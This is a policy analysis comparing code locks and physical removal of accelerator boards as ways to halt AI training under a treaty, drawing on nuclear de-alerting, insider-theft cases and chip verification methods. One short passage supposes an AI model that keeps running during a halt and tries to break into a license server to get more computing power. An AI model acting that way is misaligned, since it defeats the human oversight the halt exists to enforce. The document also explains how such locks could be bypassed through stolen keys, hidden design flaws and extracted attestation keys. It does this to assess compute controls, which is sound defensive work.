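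*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all. The batches would have to be very small. If the example site's accelerators were split into ten batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, which could reach the treaty limit in about three days. Splitting them into 1,000 batches would reduce that to 100 accelerators, which would need more than nine months, but the key holders would then have 1,000 keys to protect. They also couldn't change a key after a theft, because the matching public key is built into the security blocks' wiring, so the thief could keep unlocking every chip in that batch indefinitely.

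An attacker might also want to keep the chips off for good. A country that feared its rival would restart them, for example, might try to destroy every copy of the keys. To do the same damage to removed boards, it would have to bomb the warehouse or send someone inside.

Better AI would probably make remote attacks easier. AI models can search code for mistakes at great scale, and they could keep searching a lock's firmware or a license server's software long after human experts had given up. Defenders can run the same search first and fix what they find, but this helps much more with a server, which they can update in a day, than with circuits that left the factory years ago. Designers planning a lock in 2026 therefore have to guess how capable attackers' software will be in the 2030s.

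Code locks have a further weakness if the halt was ordered for fear of losing control over AI. A model that was still running and acting to get more computing power could try to break into a license server by itself, but it would need people willing to carry the removed boards back.

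## Speed: how fast each method stops the hardware and lets it restart

Even if everyone agreed to a restart, returning and refitting the removed boards would take days, while new licenses could restart the same site in an afternoon. The two methods differ less in how fast they stop a site, because cutting the power is always the quickest way to do that.

### Stopping

Cutting the power to the example site takes minutes. After that, the code lock or the missing parts determine how easily someone can restart the hardware.

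Chips with a firmware lock, like those with security blocks, lose their unused allowance when the power goes off. But an operator with ten of Petrie's week-long licenses saved for each chip could load them once the power returned and run for more than two months. Saved licenses don't work with security blocks, which generate new nonces after a power cut.

If the operator keeps the power on, or nobody knows where the chips are, the key holders have to wait for the licenses to run out. During one of Petrie's week-long licenses, the whole site could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, enough for more than 20 training runs at the draft treaty's limit.

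Shorter licenses would stop the chips sooner, but the key holders would have to sign more often. One calculation in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses two licenses per block per day, which would stop chips within 12 hours. That is too slow for the example site, which can reach the limit in about seven hours. With 1,000 blocks on each accelerator, six-hour licenses would require a constant 4,600 signatures a second, and any network fault longer than six hours would shut down an honest operator.

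Removing every board from the site would take about six days if 100 crews worked 20 hours a day and each crew took out one board an hour. At the pace of Iran's centrifuge crews, it would take 85 days. Removal also achieves little until it is almost finished. Halfway through, 50,000 accelerators would still be in their servers, and if someone restored the power, those accelerators could reach the limit in 14 hours.

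### How long missiles take to restore

Karas estimates that crews could restore a missile with a disabled part within days, but that restoring a large force whose warheads had been removed would take weeks to months.

Switches are the fastest method. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, crews in 1991 took no more than two days to disable 450 Minuteman II missiles with a safety switch already in each silo. Bruce Blair thought crews could disable today's force the same way in about half a day and re-enable it just as quickly.

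Estimates of how long it takes to return removed warheads to service vary much more. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives an estimate of days to weeks for warheads in a monitored central store. Blair estimated years for the whole US land-based force. For the related job of adding stored warheads to missiles that already carry some, a report described by The Washington Times (2025) gave a similar range, with months for the submarine force and three to four years for Minuteman III.

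Much of this range comes from differences in available labor and equipment, and shortages of both were also behind Blair's figure. Karas thought reinstallation, rather than transport, would be the bottleneck. Data centers also need technicians, but they are much easier to find than people qualified to mount a nuclear warhead.

### Restarting the example site

If the key holders decide to restart a site with 100,000 accelerators, each with 1,000 security blocks, they have to sign a license for every block, or 100 million in total. At an assumed 10,000 signatures a second, this takes about 2.8 hours.

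If the 12,500 boards are in a storeroom and a crew needs an hour to reinstall each one, 100 crews working 20 hours a day would reinstall 2,000 a day and finish in just over six days, not counting transport and testing. With two technicians per crew and two shifts a day, the owner would need 400 people.

| Method | Assumptions | Whole site | First 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware lock | One license per chip, 10,000 signatures a second | 10 seconds | Under a second |
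| Security blocks | 1,000 per chip, 10,000 signatures a second | 2.8 hours | 100 seconds |
| Security blocks | 10,000 per chip, 10,000 signatures a second | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| Boards removed | 500 crews, 1 hour per board | 1.3 days | 1 hour |
| Boards removed | 100 crews, 1 hour per board | 6.3 days | 2 hours |
| Boards removed | 100 crews, 3 hours per board | 19 days | 6 hours |
| Boards removed | 10 crews, 1 hour per board | 63 days | 13 hours |

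At a locked site, gathering a quorum of key holders would probably take longer than signing. Re-enablement time starts with the decision to restart, so it includes this step. If the key holders need two days to reach the vault and open it, signing adds only about 6%. A very slow signing service could matter, though. With 10,000 blocks per chip and 1,000 signatures a second, signing would take almost 12 days, longer than 100 crews would need to refit the boards. The key holders could shorten that by buying more signing machines.

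If the boards have been removed, how long a restart takes depends mainly on how many crews the owner is willing to pay to reinstall them. The time per board might vary from half an hour to three hours, a factor of six, while the owner could hire ten crews or 500, a factor of 50. It would be hard to limit the number of crews through an agreement.

Transport matters less, at least over short distances. One hundred crews would use 2,000 boards a day, or 16 truckloads of 125. But storing the boards in another country could easily add more time than refitting them takes. Testing can overlap with installation, so two days of tests on each server would add only about two days at the end.

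The construction of xAI's Colossus data center suggests that these numbers are reasonable. According to NVIDIA, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, and the whole facility, with about 100,000 accelerators, took 122 days to build. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't give the number of accelerators in place when training began, so the 19 days may apply to only part of the site. Putting boards back into servers that already have power and cables should be faster than installing whole racks, as the Colossus crews did.

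Hardware that has been off for a long time may also fail when it comes back on. Bailey and Barish raised this worry about missiles, comparing them to light bulbs, which tend to fail when switched on. Both methods would face this problem because both leave the accelerators without power. If 2% of the servers failed, the owner would have 250 to repair, but the rest could start work.

### A cheat doesn't need the whole site

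An operator breaking an agreement could start training on the first boards and add the rest as crews reinstalled them. With 100 crews, the site would gain 16,000 working accelerators a day. Total computation would grow with the square of the time, because each day adds more chips while the earlier ones keep running. The operator would reach 10^24 operations after about 46 hours, with more than two-thirds of the boards still in storage.

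With a tenth as many crews, the operator would take only about three times as long, or six days. A single crew working 20 hours a day would finish in 19 days with about 3,000 accelerators. Real training would lose some time whenever the operator added servers, but probably not enough to change these estimates much.

Someone with stolen signing keys could restart the hardware in about eight hours, including the time to sign the licenses. An operator with neither the keys nor a way around the lock couldn't restart it at all. Removing boards delays a restart by a fairly predictable amount, provided the operator can get to them. A lock might hold for a year or be useless from the first day, depending on what the operator has stolen or learned.

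A quick restart saves money when a halt ends lawfully. If the $3 billion worth of accelerators lasts three years, each idle day costs about $2.7 million. A quick restart also makes the halt easier to agree to, since neither government has to worry that its hardware will still be off after its rival has restarted. But in a breakout, it leaves other countries less time to respond.

Governments have tended to accept nuclear measures that they could quickly undo. For example, UNIDIR reports that US Strategic Command approved of the 1994 agreement on missile targets because it was "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential".

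### The race to restart

Bailey and Barish feared that two countries with disabled missiles might race to restore them in a crisis, which they called a "regeneration-of-arms race". Once restoration began, neither country would know whether the other meant to stop short of war, so both would be tempted to strike first.

They also warned that a country that never practiced for the race would lose the ability to restore its weapons in an emergency, but that practice was expensive and might lose its funding in peacetime. Even a well-prepared country might hesitate to restore its weapons. They quoted Senator Bob Smith, who argued that restoring missiles in a crisis would look so provocative that the United States should regard de-alerting as permanent disarmament.

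The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that there would be no race if the United States planned never to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis. Submarines at sea would deter an attack in the meantime.

UNIDIR called the race a "straw man" because a similar one could already happen. In a crisis, the United States and Russia would send more submarines to sea and load weapons onto bombers, which would look much like restoring disabled missiles. UNIDIR also calculated that if all the long-range nuclear weapons of both countries were off alert, about 37 Russian or 88 American warheads would survive a surprise attack in their silos. Striking first would still be suicidal, since 37 warheads fired at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties.

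Not everyone in the military feared that rearming during a crisis would make it more dangerous. In about 1989, General Colin Powell warned that loading nuclear weapons back onto ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, but two years later he ordered the surface fleet to unload them. Kristensen's *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired Russian colonel, told a UN meeting that Russia and the United States could greatly reduce their alert levels without making crises more dangerous. The Obama administration had just concluded the opposite in its 2010 nuclear review, which kept the missiles on alert partly because an enemy might attack before the United States had finished making them ready to launch again.

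These replies apply only partly to AI. Surviving warheads make winning a race between missile forces pointless, but a country that resumes training second has no comparable way to cancel its rival's head start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' answer doesn't work for a halt that both sides expect to end. UNIDIR's point about existing forces applies better, since companies and countries already compete to train AI when no halt is in place.

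The length of the head start also matters. In Gan's model of a pause, the two countries are six months apart, so a head start of a few days would probably make little difference, but two months could make a large difference. Karas, who wanted equal restoration times, concluded that "any de-alerting scheme should also have a well-considered re-alerting scheme".

Physical removal would often fail this test. A country with 500 crews could reinstall the boards at the example site in a little over a day, while one with 50 would need almost two weeks. The first country might also have more powerful chips, so each board would restore more computing power, much as each SS-18 missile would have given Russia back ten warheads. Practicing reinstallation is also awkward, because a drill with 125 boards leaves the country with 1,000 working accelerators.

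A code lock would make it easier for both countries to restart at the same pace. A joint licensing body could unlock, for example, 1% of each country's computing power a day, and could rehearse the process on a few chips. But if one country had secretly found a way around its lock, it could restart within hours while the other was still waiting for signatures.

### Delays built into the license

The key holders could slow a locked site's restart by waiting, say, 30 days after each request before signing, or by signing for only 1,000 accelerators a day, which would spread the restart of a 100,000-accelerator site over 100 days. Either delay would give other governments time to object and keep a quorum of frightened key holders from releasing everything overnight. But if the signing service alone enforced the delay, someone with stolen keys could sign at once on another computer.

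Chip makers could also build the delay into the chip. The security block that accepts only one guess a second already imposes a very short delay. A designer could make a block that generates a nonce but accepts no license for it until 30 days' worth of clock cycles have passed, even from someone with the right keys. All the chips could wait at the same time, so the wait for the whole site would also be 30 days.

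This would burden honest operators. A block loses its count when its power is cut, so an ordinary power failure in a working data center would also mean a month's wait. The designer could exempt short outages, but the chip would need a trustworthy way to tell them apart from a halt. The chips would also have to stay powered throughout the wait. If idle accelerators used a tenth of their full power, the site would draw several megawatts for the whole month.

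Both kinds of delay help against stolen license keys and hasty key holders, but not against someone who bypasses the lock. An attacker who rewires the chip to work without a license also removes the waiting period, because it is part of the same circuit. With a firmware lock, stealing the chip maker's signing key has the same effect.

### Locking first and removing parts afterward

A government could use both methods in sequence, first cutting the power and withholding new licenses, then sending in crews to remove the boards. The United States did something similar with its Minuteman II missiles. Crews set the safety switches within a few days and later removed the warheads and missiles from the silos, although those weapons were due to be destroyed.

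The lock would protect the boards still in their servers while the crews worked, and it would make any boards stolen from storage less useful. It would add only a few hours to the six days of refitting needed for a lawful restart, as long as the quorum met during those six days.

An attacker could also overlap the two delays. A state that needed six months to defeat the lock could refit the boards during the last week, so the total would still be about six months. If it had found a way around the lock in advance, it would need only the six days of refitting, or 46 hours to reach the treaty limit. Using both methods is still stronger than using a lock alone, because the site can't restart as soon as the lock is broken.

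Today's chips have no such lock, so crews would have to remove the boards first and install the lock later, perhaps on test benches at the storeroom. Each board would need power for the update, so a working bench would be a small AI server, and inspectors would want to limit the number of benches.

### A module stored apart

A chip maker could instead design each server with a small removable module that holds a secret, without which the accelerators would not accept a license. During a halt, the modules would be stored in a vault, possibly abroad, while the boards stayed in the building. No published design for such a module seems to exist, but the arming plugs that the United States ordered in 1962 worked in a similar way.

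The example site would need 12,500 modules. If a crew could insert one in five minutes, 100 crews would finish in about ten hours, and bringing the modules from the vault would probably take longer. An attacker who had stolen the signing keys remotely would still have to collect the modules.

Where the removed parts are kept makes a large difference to how fast the hardware can restart. Bailey and Barish considered removing safety switches or batteries from submarine missiles. Keeping these parts on board would barely delay a launch, but if the Navy kept them ashore, the submarine would have to surface or return to port to collect them. For AI hardware, modules stored in the next room would delay a restart by less than a day, while modules in a foreign vault might never be returned.

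Karas noted that small parts are easier to put back secretly than warheads. Someone could carry 125 modules in a backpack, enough to enable 1,000 accelerators. If every module held the same secret, an attacker who extracted it from one could also make working copies. Giving each module its own secret would prevent this, but crews would then have to match every module to its server, and a lost module would leave eight accelerators unusable until the chip maker supplied a replacement. Attackers would also have a reason to steal the chip maker's means of producing replacements.

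The module also has the same main weakness as built-in delays. Once an attacker bypasses the lock, the accelerator no longer checks for a license or a module, so the attacker can use it immediately. If the boards had also been removed and stored, the attacker would still have to fetch and refit them.

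## Insiders: who could restart the hardware from within

People with legitimate access to the signing keys or the storeroom can restart halted hardware without defeating the code lock or breaking in. In the nuclear field, Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Keeping chips off with a code lock depends on different people than keeping their removed parts in a storeroom. The first five rows of the table cover code locks, and the last three cover physical removal.

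| Insider | What this person could do alone | Hardware at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sole holder of a signing key | Sign licenses, or copy the key for someone else | Every accelerator the key covers |
| License-server employee | Slip extra requests in among the approved ones | Depends on whether anything limits the number of signatures |
| Employee with the chip maker's firmware key | Approve firmware that has no lock | Every chip with a firmware lock |
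| Chip designer | Leave a hidden way around the lock | Every chip of that design |
| Factory employee | Alter the circuit, or copy any secrets programmed into the chips | One production run |
| Storage guard | Let a thief in, or carry parts out | Whatever can leave before someone counts |
| Technician | Keep a board and report it broken | Eight accelerators per board |
| Site manager | Falsify the inventory | Possibly hundreds of boards |

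Someone with the only signing key for the example site could license all 100,000 accelerators in an afternoon, while a guard who smuggled out one board a night would need four months to collect 1,000.

If a corrupt key holder signed a license, the chips could not detect the misuse, because the license would be authentic. Better circuits would not help, because firmware and hardware versions of the lock share the same approval mechanism, as Petrie notes. Adding security blocks would not help either, since even ten thousand of them would all accept the license.

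Designers and factory staff have to act years before the halt, and an audit of the design might expose them, whereas key holders can act at any time.

### How much a quorum helps

The usual protection against a corrupt key holder is to require several signatures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum of independent parties for this reason.

If a restart requires signatures from three of five key holders, and each holder has a 5% chance of becoming corrupt during the halt, independently of the others, then the probability that corrupt holders could restart the site is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860. If a single person held the key, it would be 5%, or 1 in 20. The chance that exactly three of the five are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. The chance that four or all five are corrupt adds another 0.003%.

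The same rule lets three holders block a lawful restart, since their refusal leaves only two signatures. They might refuse on principle or for political ends. A signature is also lost if a holder has died or lost the key. The last column below assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that corrupt holders can restart the site | Refusals that block a lawful restart | Chance of a block |
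|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five code holders to approve a restart is a sensible compromise if an unauthorized restart and a permanent shutdown are about equally bad. A government that feared an unauthorized restart more would require four.

Long halts weaken the protection because stolen keys accumulate. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of copying any one holder's key, and the copies keep working, the chance that they have at least three after five years is about 8%, which is higher than the 5% risk of relying on a single holder for one year.

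Cryptographers can split one signing key into shares and periodically replace all the shares without changing the public key in the chips. A thief would then have to steal three shares between one replacement and the next. With yearly replacement, the risk over five years falls to about 0.6%. Replacing the shares does not protect against a corrupt holder who keeps the job.

If the quorum rule is only a setting on the license server, one administrator might be able to switch it off. Splitting the key avoids this, as long as no computer ever assembles the whole key. Alternatively, each chip could check three separate signatures itself, which would require more circuitry or more time.

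### Key holders who fail together

The arithmetic above depends heavily on insiders acting independently, and real insiders often fail together. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers cooperated, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage, forced the two men to help, and left with £26 million. Both managers may have been honest, and a background check would not have found anything wrong with them.

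Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Shared working conditions can also corrupt a group. In 2014, US Air Force investigators found that 34 missile launch officers had been cheating on their monthly exams, and the service eventually decertified 92, according to *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. The Air Force had screened all these officers for one of its most sensitive jobs.

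Choosing key holders from different countries and employers would reduce such risks and make kidnapping them harder to coordinate, though a lawful restart would take longer to arrange.

The most serious risk of key holders cheating together comes from a government that controls several of them. If one state appoints three of the five holders and has a 5% chance of deciding to cheat, the chance of misuse goes back up to 5%, the same as with a single key, because its three appointees sign when it tells them to.

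If the state appoints only two of the five holders, it has to corrupt one of the other three. If each of them has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the state would succeed about 14% of the time. Requiring four signatures would cut this to 0.7%, but then any two holders could block a lawful restart, including two that a rival had appointed.

### Keeping the keys

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends storing the keys in certified hardware security modules, hardened devices that sign messages internally and are designed never to release the key. A corrupt employee in the room with the device could make it sign licenses, but could not easily take the key away.

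Many nuclear sites also use a two-person rule, under which nobody may work alone with a weapon or its controls. Key holders could apply the same rule to the signing device and choose the two people from different organizations. The paper's precautions against losing the keys increase the risk of insider theft, since every backup copy in another city needs guards, who could steal it.

License-server staff are harder to control in a partial halt. With 1,000 accelerators still running, the server has to approve about ten million requests a week. In the main security-block design, each request is a random number that doesn't reveal which chip produced it, so an employee could mix in requests from accelerators that are supposed to be off. Adding 1% to the week's requests would keep ten extra accelerators running. The signing device should therefore stop after an agreed number of signatures. An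 employee could still approve requests from the wrong chips, but the total computing power in use would stay within the agreed amount.

A separate key for each batch of chips limits how many chips a corrupt insider can unlock only if different people hold the keys. If the same five people hold every key, and any three of them can unlock a batch together, someone who corrupts three can unlock every batch.

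Dividing the site among ten groups of five key holders, each responsible for 10,000 accelerators, would make a serious breach more likely. The chance that at least one group failed would be about 1.2%, ten times the risk for a single group, and even 10,000 accelerators can reach the draft treaty's training limit within days. Batches of 100 accelerators would be much safer, but the site would then need 5,000 key holders.

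A theft from Nvidia shows how long a stolen signing key can remain useful. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ hacked the company and demanded that it remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards (Windows Central, *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*). The hackers then released two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers, the software through which an operating system controls hardware. Nvidia confirmed the break-in and the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information, but not the hackers' claim to have taken a terabyte of data (*Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022)).

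Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Threatpost reported that malware signed with the certificates soon appeared, including programs that steal passwords and control computers remotely. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* expected Microsoft to add them to its list of certificates that Windows rejects, but a chip with the public key built into its wiring has no such list.

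The published accounts describe outside hackers, though an outsider with employee passwords can do much of what an insider can. The certificates were for PC software, and nothing in those accounts suggests that the hackers obtained the firmware keys for Nvidia's chips. But a lock for the H100 would depend on a firmware key that Nvidia would also have to guard.

### Eight zeros

The people in charge of a lock may also disable it because it gets in their way. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later argued for taking nuclear missiles off high alert. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the missiles' unlock code to 00000000 because it worried more about delaying an authorized launch than about an unauthorized one. Launch crews had to check that nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero. When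 Blair told Robert McNamara, who had the locks installed while he was defense secretary, McNamara was outraged. By Blair's account, the locks came into real use only in 1977.

The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

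Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual that gave 00000000 as the setting for the code dials "under normal conditions", and a launch checklist that had no step for entering a different code. The Air Force could argue that a real launch would not have been normal conditions. On that point, Blair relied on the checklist and on his own and other former officers' memories.

Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes a program to remove the unlock code from the launch centers and send it to crews with the launch order instead. Whatever the digits were, the crews evidently had the code before this change, so it could not have stopped them from launching.

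The command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and planned to let one officer sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, so it needed a technical barrier to replace the second officer's oversight.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the Minuteman code was not a PAL, because it controlled the missile's launch system and not the warhead. Blair's story is therefore not evidence that anyone set PALs to zero, but it is good evidence that an organization may make a lock useless if the lock could stop it from doing its main job.

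A data-center operator would have similar motives in a partial halt. If network faults kept shutting down its remaining accelerators, it would press for month-long licenses or a server that approved every request automatically, either of which would make the lock largely ineffective.

### Theft from guarded storage

Removed boards would be kept in a storeroom, probably with alarms and guards. The Russian naval base at Andreeva Guba had both, but on July 29, 1993, thieves took 1.8 kilograms of enriched uranium in fuel rods with the complicity of the guard on duty at the alarm post, according to Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) reports that security forces discovered the loss, arrested the thieves and recovered the uranium the same day.

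Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, so hiring more guards may not improve security.

A thief who steals slowly can go unnoticed for months. Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, where his job included weighing and accounting for highly enriched uranium. In 1992, he repeatedly waited until he was alone, filled a small glass vial with uranium and carried it home in his bag. *Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015) estimates that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months and collected about 1.5 kilograms.

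The laboratory's accounts allowed for losses of around 3% during processing, and Smirnov kept his thefts to about 1%. The room apparently had no camera and no two-person rule, and nobody checked for radiation at the exits. Police caught him by accident: they were following three of his neighbors over some stolen batteries when he ran into the neighbors at a railway station.

Accelerators are much easier to account for than uranium powder, because inspectors can record their serial numbers and no chips should be lost in processing. A technician who took home one accelerator a day would need nearly three years to collect 1,000.

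Breakage is the closest equivalent to Smirnov's loss allowance. A site manager who falsely wrote off 1% of the boards as damaged would have 1,000 accelerators at once, and could blame careless crews. The draft treaty's rule on broken chips would help, since the written-off boards would still count as working.

Stealing much more would probably take accomplices. In 1998, workers at a nuclear facility in Russia's Chelyabinsk region plotted to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but Potter and Sokova report that the authorities stopped them before they removed any. Potter and Sokova also warn that the known cases may not be typical, because more skilled thieves may never have been caught. Most of the known thieves of 1992–1995 were poor employees acting alone who had little idea how to find a buyer.

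A storeroom for the removed boards can also require more than one person to open it. The door could have two locks, with keys held by different organizations, and two people could escort every board that goes in or out. Even if both escorts were corrupt, they would still have to move the boards and get them past everyone else at the site.

### When the host state gives the order

Two-person rules and separate employers work only as long as the host government wants them to. If it decides to restart the hardware, the guards, technicians and site managers are no longer breaking the rules by helping. The government can order all of them to cooperate at once and replace anyone who refuses. Foreign inspectors could report the restart but not stop it, as in Iran.

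A code lock can put some key holders beyond the state's reach, depending on who they are. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement, but leaves the choice open. A domestic regulator would offer no protection against a government that wanted to restart the chips, because the regulator would have to obey it. If three of five key holders were abroad, the government could order only two signatures. The foreign holders' signing devices and backups would also have to be abroad, or soldiers could seize them.

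If Nvidia's chips had a firmware lock, the US government could try to compel the company to approve firmware without the lock, and the foreign key holders could not prevent it. China has no such power over Nvidia, but it could put the same pressure on Huawei. A state that hosts its own chip maker may therefore control everyone it needs to bypass a firmware lock.

Security blocks are stronger in this respect because a chip maker cannot rewire chips it has already sold. But its engineers would still know the design better than anyone else, and the state could have ordered them years earlier to leave a hidden flaw in it.

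Physical removal protects against the host state only if the parts leave the country. The state would not command the guards abroad, and neither a stolen signing key nor a designer's hidden flaw would bring the parts back. For a state that makes its own chips, foreign storage is the safer method against a government order to restart the hardware. But it would mean sending $3 billion worth of accelerators abroad and relying on another country's guards, whereas a code lock could keep the hardware at home and put only the keys out of the state's reach.

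## Verification: how an outsider could check each method

Governments that agree to halt AI training will want to check on one another. A rival government or an international inspectorate needs to find out whether a country's declared hardware is off now, whether anyone would notice a restart in time to respond, and whether the country also has undeclared hardware.

Neither method helps to find undeclared hardware, such as chips that never had a lock or intact servers kept outside declared buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of hunting for secret data centers, partly because a cheat could spread a training run over many small sites. It also predicts that interviews and whistleblower programs would be effective. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to help, for example by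 looking for unexplained new buildings in satellite images or noticing when a rival's AI researchers suddenly change their habits.

### What an inspector must believe about a lock

A locked accelerator looks just like an unlocked one. To be confident that a site's locked chips can't run, an inspector has to believe that the design contains no way around the lock, that the chips in the building match the design, and that only the declared key holders can sign licenses.

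Auditors need to check each chip design only once, but they must not miss anything. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that every route data can take through the chip passes several security blocks. On a chip the size of an H100, that means tracing routes through 80 billion transistors. Software would do most of the tracing, but the auditors would need the complete layout from the chip maker.

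A deliberate weakness is harder to find than an accidental one. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that engineers from rival countries review a lock's design together and make its designers justify every choice, so that unjustified choices stand out. This should work better for software and chip logic, parts of which mathematicians can prove correct, than for tamper-proof enclosures, where the science is less settled.

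Random number generators are another weak point, because a rigged one can produce output that looks random. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests having some blocks use a stored counter instead.

### Taking chips apart

Even if the design is sound, the factory may have built a different chip. To check, technicians grind or etch a chip away layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files. This destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that X-ray methods either lack resolution or need a synchrotron, a large research machine that produces intense beams.

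Some layers also cost much more to image than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that a high-quality image of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, costs 16 times as much as an image of a wiring layer. Inspectors could therefore afford to image only a few chips.

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes the best public test of imaging, run by a German-led team. The researchers had four real chips and their design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one of them made 40 small changes to the design files, and the others looked for mismatches without knowing where the changes were. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometers, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row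 of logic cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

AI accelerators are harder to check because they are far bigger and factories make them with processes labeled 7 nanometers or smaller. The 10,000 security blocks on one accelerator would contain about 100 million logic gates. At Bochum's rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to investigate about 33,000 false alarms in the security blocks alone. They would then have to examine the rest of the chip for unlocked routes.

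Dorschel and colleagues later reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method and found every planted change. But they also found pairs of cells that do different jobs and look the same in these images. All four chips had such pairs, and the 28-nanometer chip had the most. Sharper pictures alone might therefore not be enough, though they say more expensive kinds of imaging could tell some of the pairs apart. They propose a low-cost remedy, which is to identify the look-alike cells in advance and forbid designers to use them. This would not help with chips already in service, such as the H100.

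A clean result also applies only to the chips that the inspectors took apart and destroyed. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could put a hidden change, known as a hardware Trojan, into only part of a batch.

### Who can sign

Inspectors can't tell whether someone has copied a signing key. Copying leaves no mark on the original, and licenses signed on another computer don't appear in the records of the declared signing device. Inspectors could watch the key holders generate the key inside sealed devices and return later to check the seals. They would also have to confirm that the public key built into the chips matches the signing key, and that the chips don't accept any other key. For a firmware lock, they would have the same doubts about the chip maker's firmware key.

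Rivals could avoid much of this by splitting the key so that every license needs a share from each of them. The United States would then have to trust only its own guards, since nobody could sign without the American share. This works only if nobody has ever had the whole key, and it lets any one rival block the restart.

### Attestation

Inspectors can't learn anything from imaging about the chips that remain in service, so they would need another way to check those. With attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself using a private key stored inside it. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* how this separates the company that runs a computer from the company that secures it. For example, a customer using a cloud provider's machine relies on the processor's maker, rather than the provider, for proof that the machine ran the right code.

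During a halt, the statement might include the chip's identity number, firmware version and remaining license allowance. Collecting these statements takes far less effort than any other check on a lock, because a computer could gather them from all 100,000 accelerators at the example site, perhaps within minutes, without a visit.

But the signature proves only that the signer had the right private key. An operator who extracts the key from a chip can sign false reports that inspectors would accept. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech obtained attestation keys by attacking Intel and AMD server processors, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. They showed that they could also break the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on those processors as its starting point of trust.

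Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access. SC Media, a security news site, reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly worries about remote hackers, but during a halt, the operator under inspection has constant physical access to the hardware. A design in which the accelerator reports directly to the inspectors, without relying on the processor beside it, might avoid this failure, but it would need its own tests against attackers with physical access to the chip.

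Attestation also needs electricity. If the site has no power, inspectors can't use it to tell a chip that is off from one that someone has taken away to rewire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log every time they lose power, so that the owner has to explain the gaps. That would help at a working data center, but a long halt would appear in the log as a single gap lasting years.

### Power readings

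A site's electricity use can help show whether its chips are switched off. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors measure a site's power, heat and network traffic without access to the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, power readings are unlikely to reliably distinguish forbidden training from permitted work if a state tries to disguise the training. In a complete halt, though, inspectors only have to determine whether the chips are on or off.

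At full load, the example site draws about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator including cooling. If the operator secretly restarted 1,000 accelerators, they would draw about 1.3 megawatts, which should be obvious at a site running little besides lights and alarms. Sixteen accelerators would draw about 21 kilowatts and might go unnoticed, but they would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit.

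A power meter is much less useful in a partial halt. If 1,000 accelerators are running lawfully, switching on another 100 raises power use by only 10%, and a busy week might do the same. An operator could also bypass the meter with a diesel generator, so inspectors would need to watch the yard for generators as well.

### Looking for what isn't there

An inspector can check whether crews have removed the accelerator boards by sliding a server out of its rack, lifting the lid and looking at the space that held its eight accelerators. The inspector should also check the expansion slots, since some accelerators are cards that fit there.

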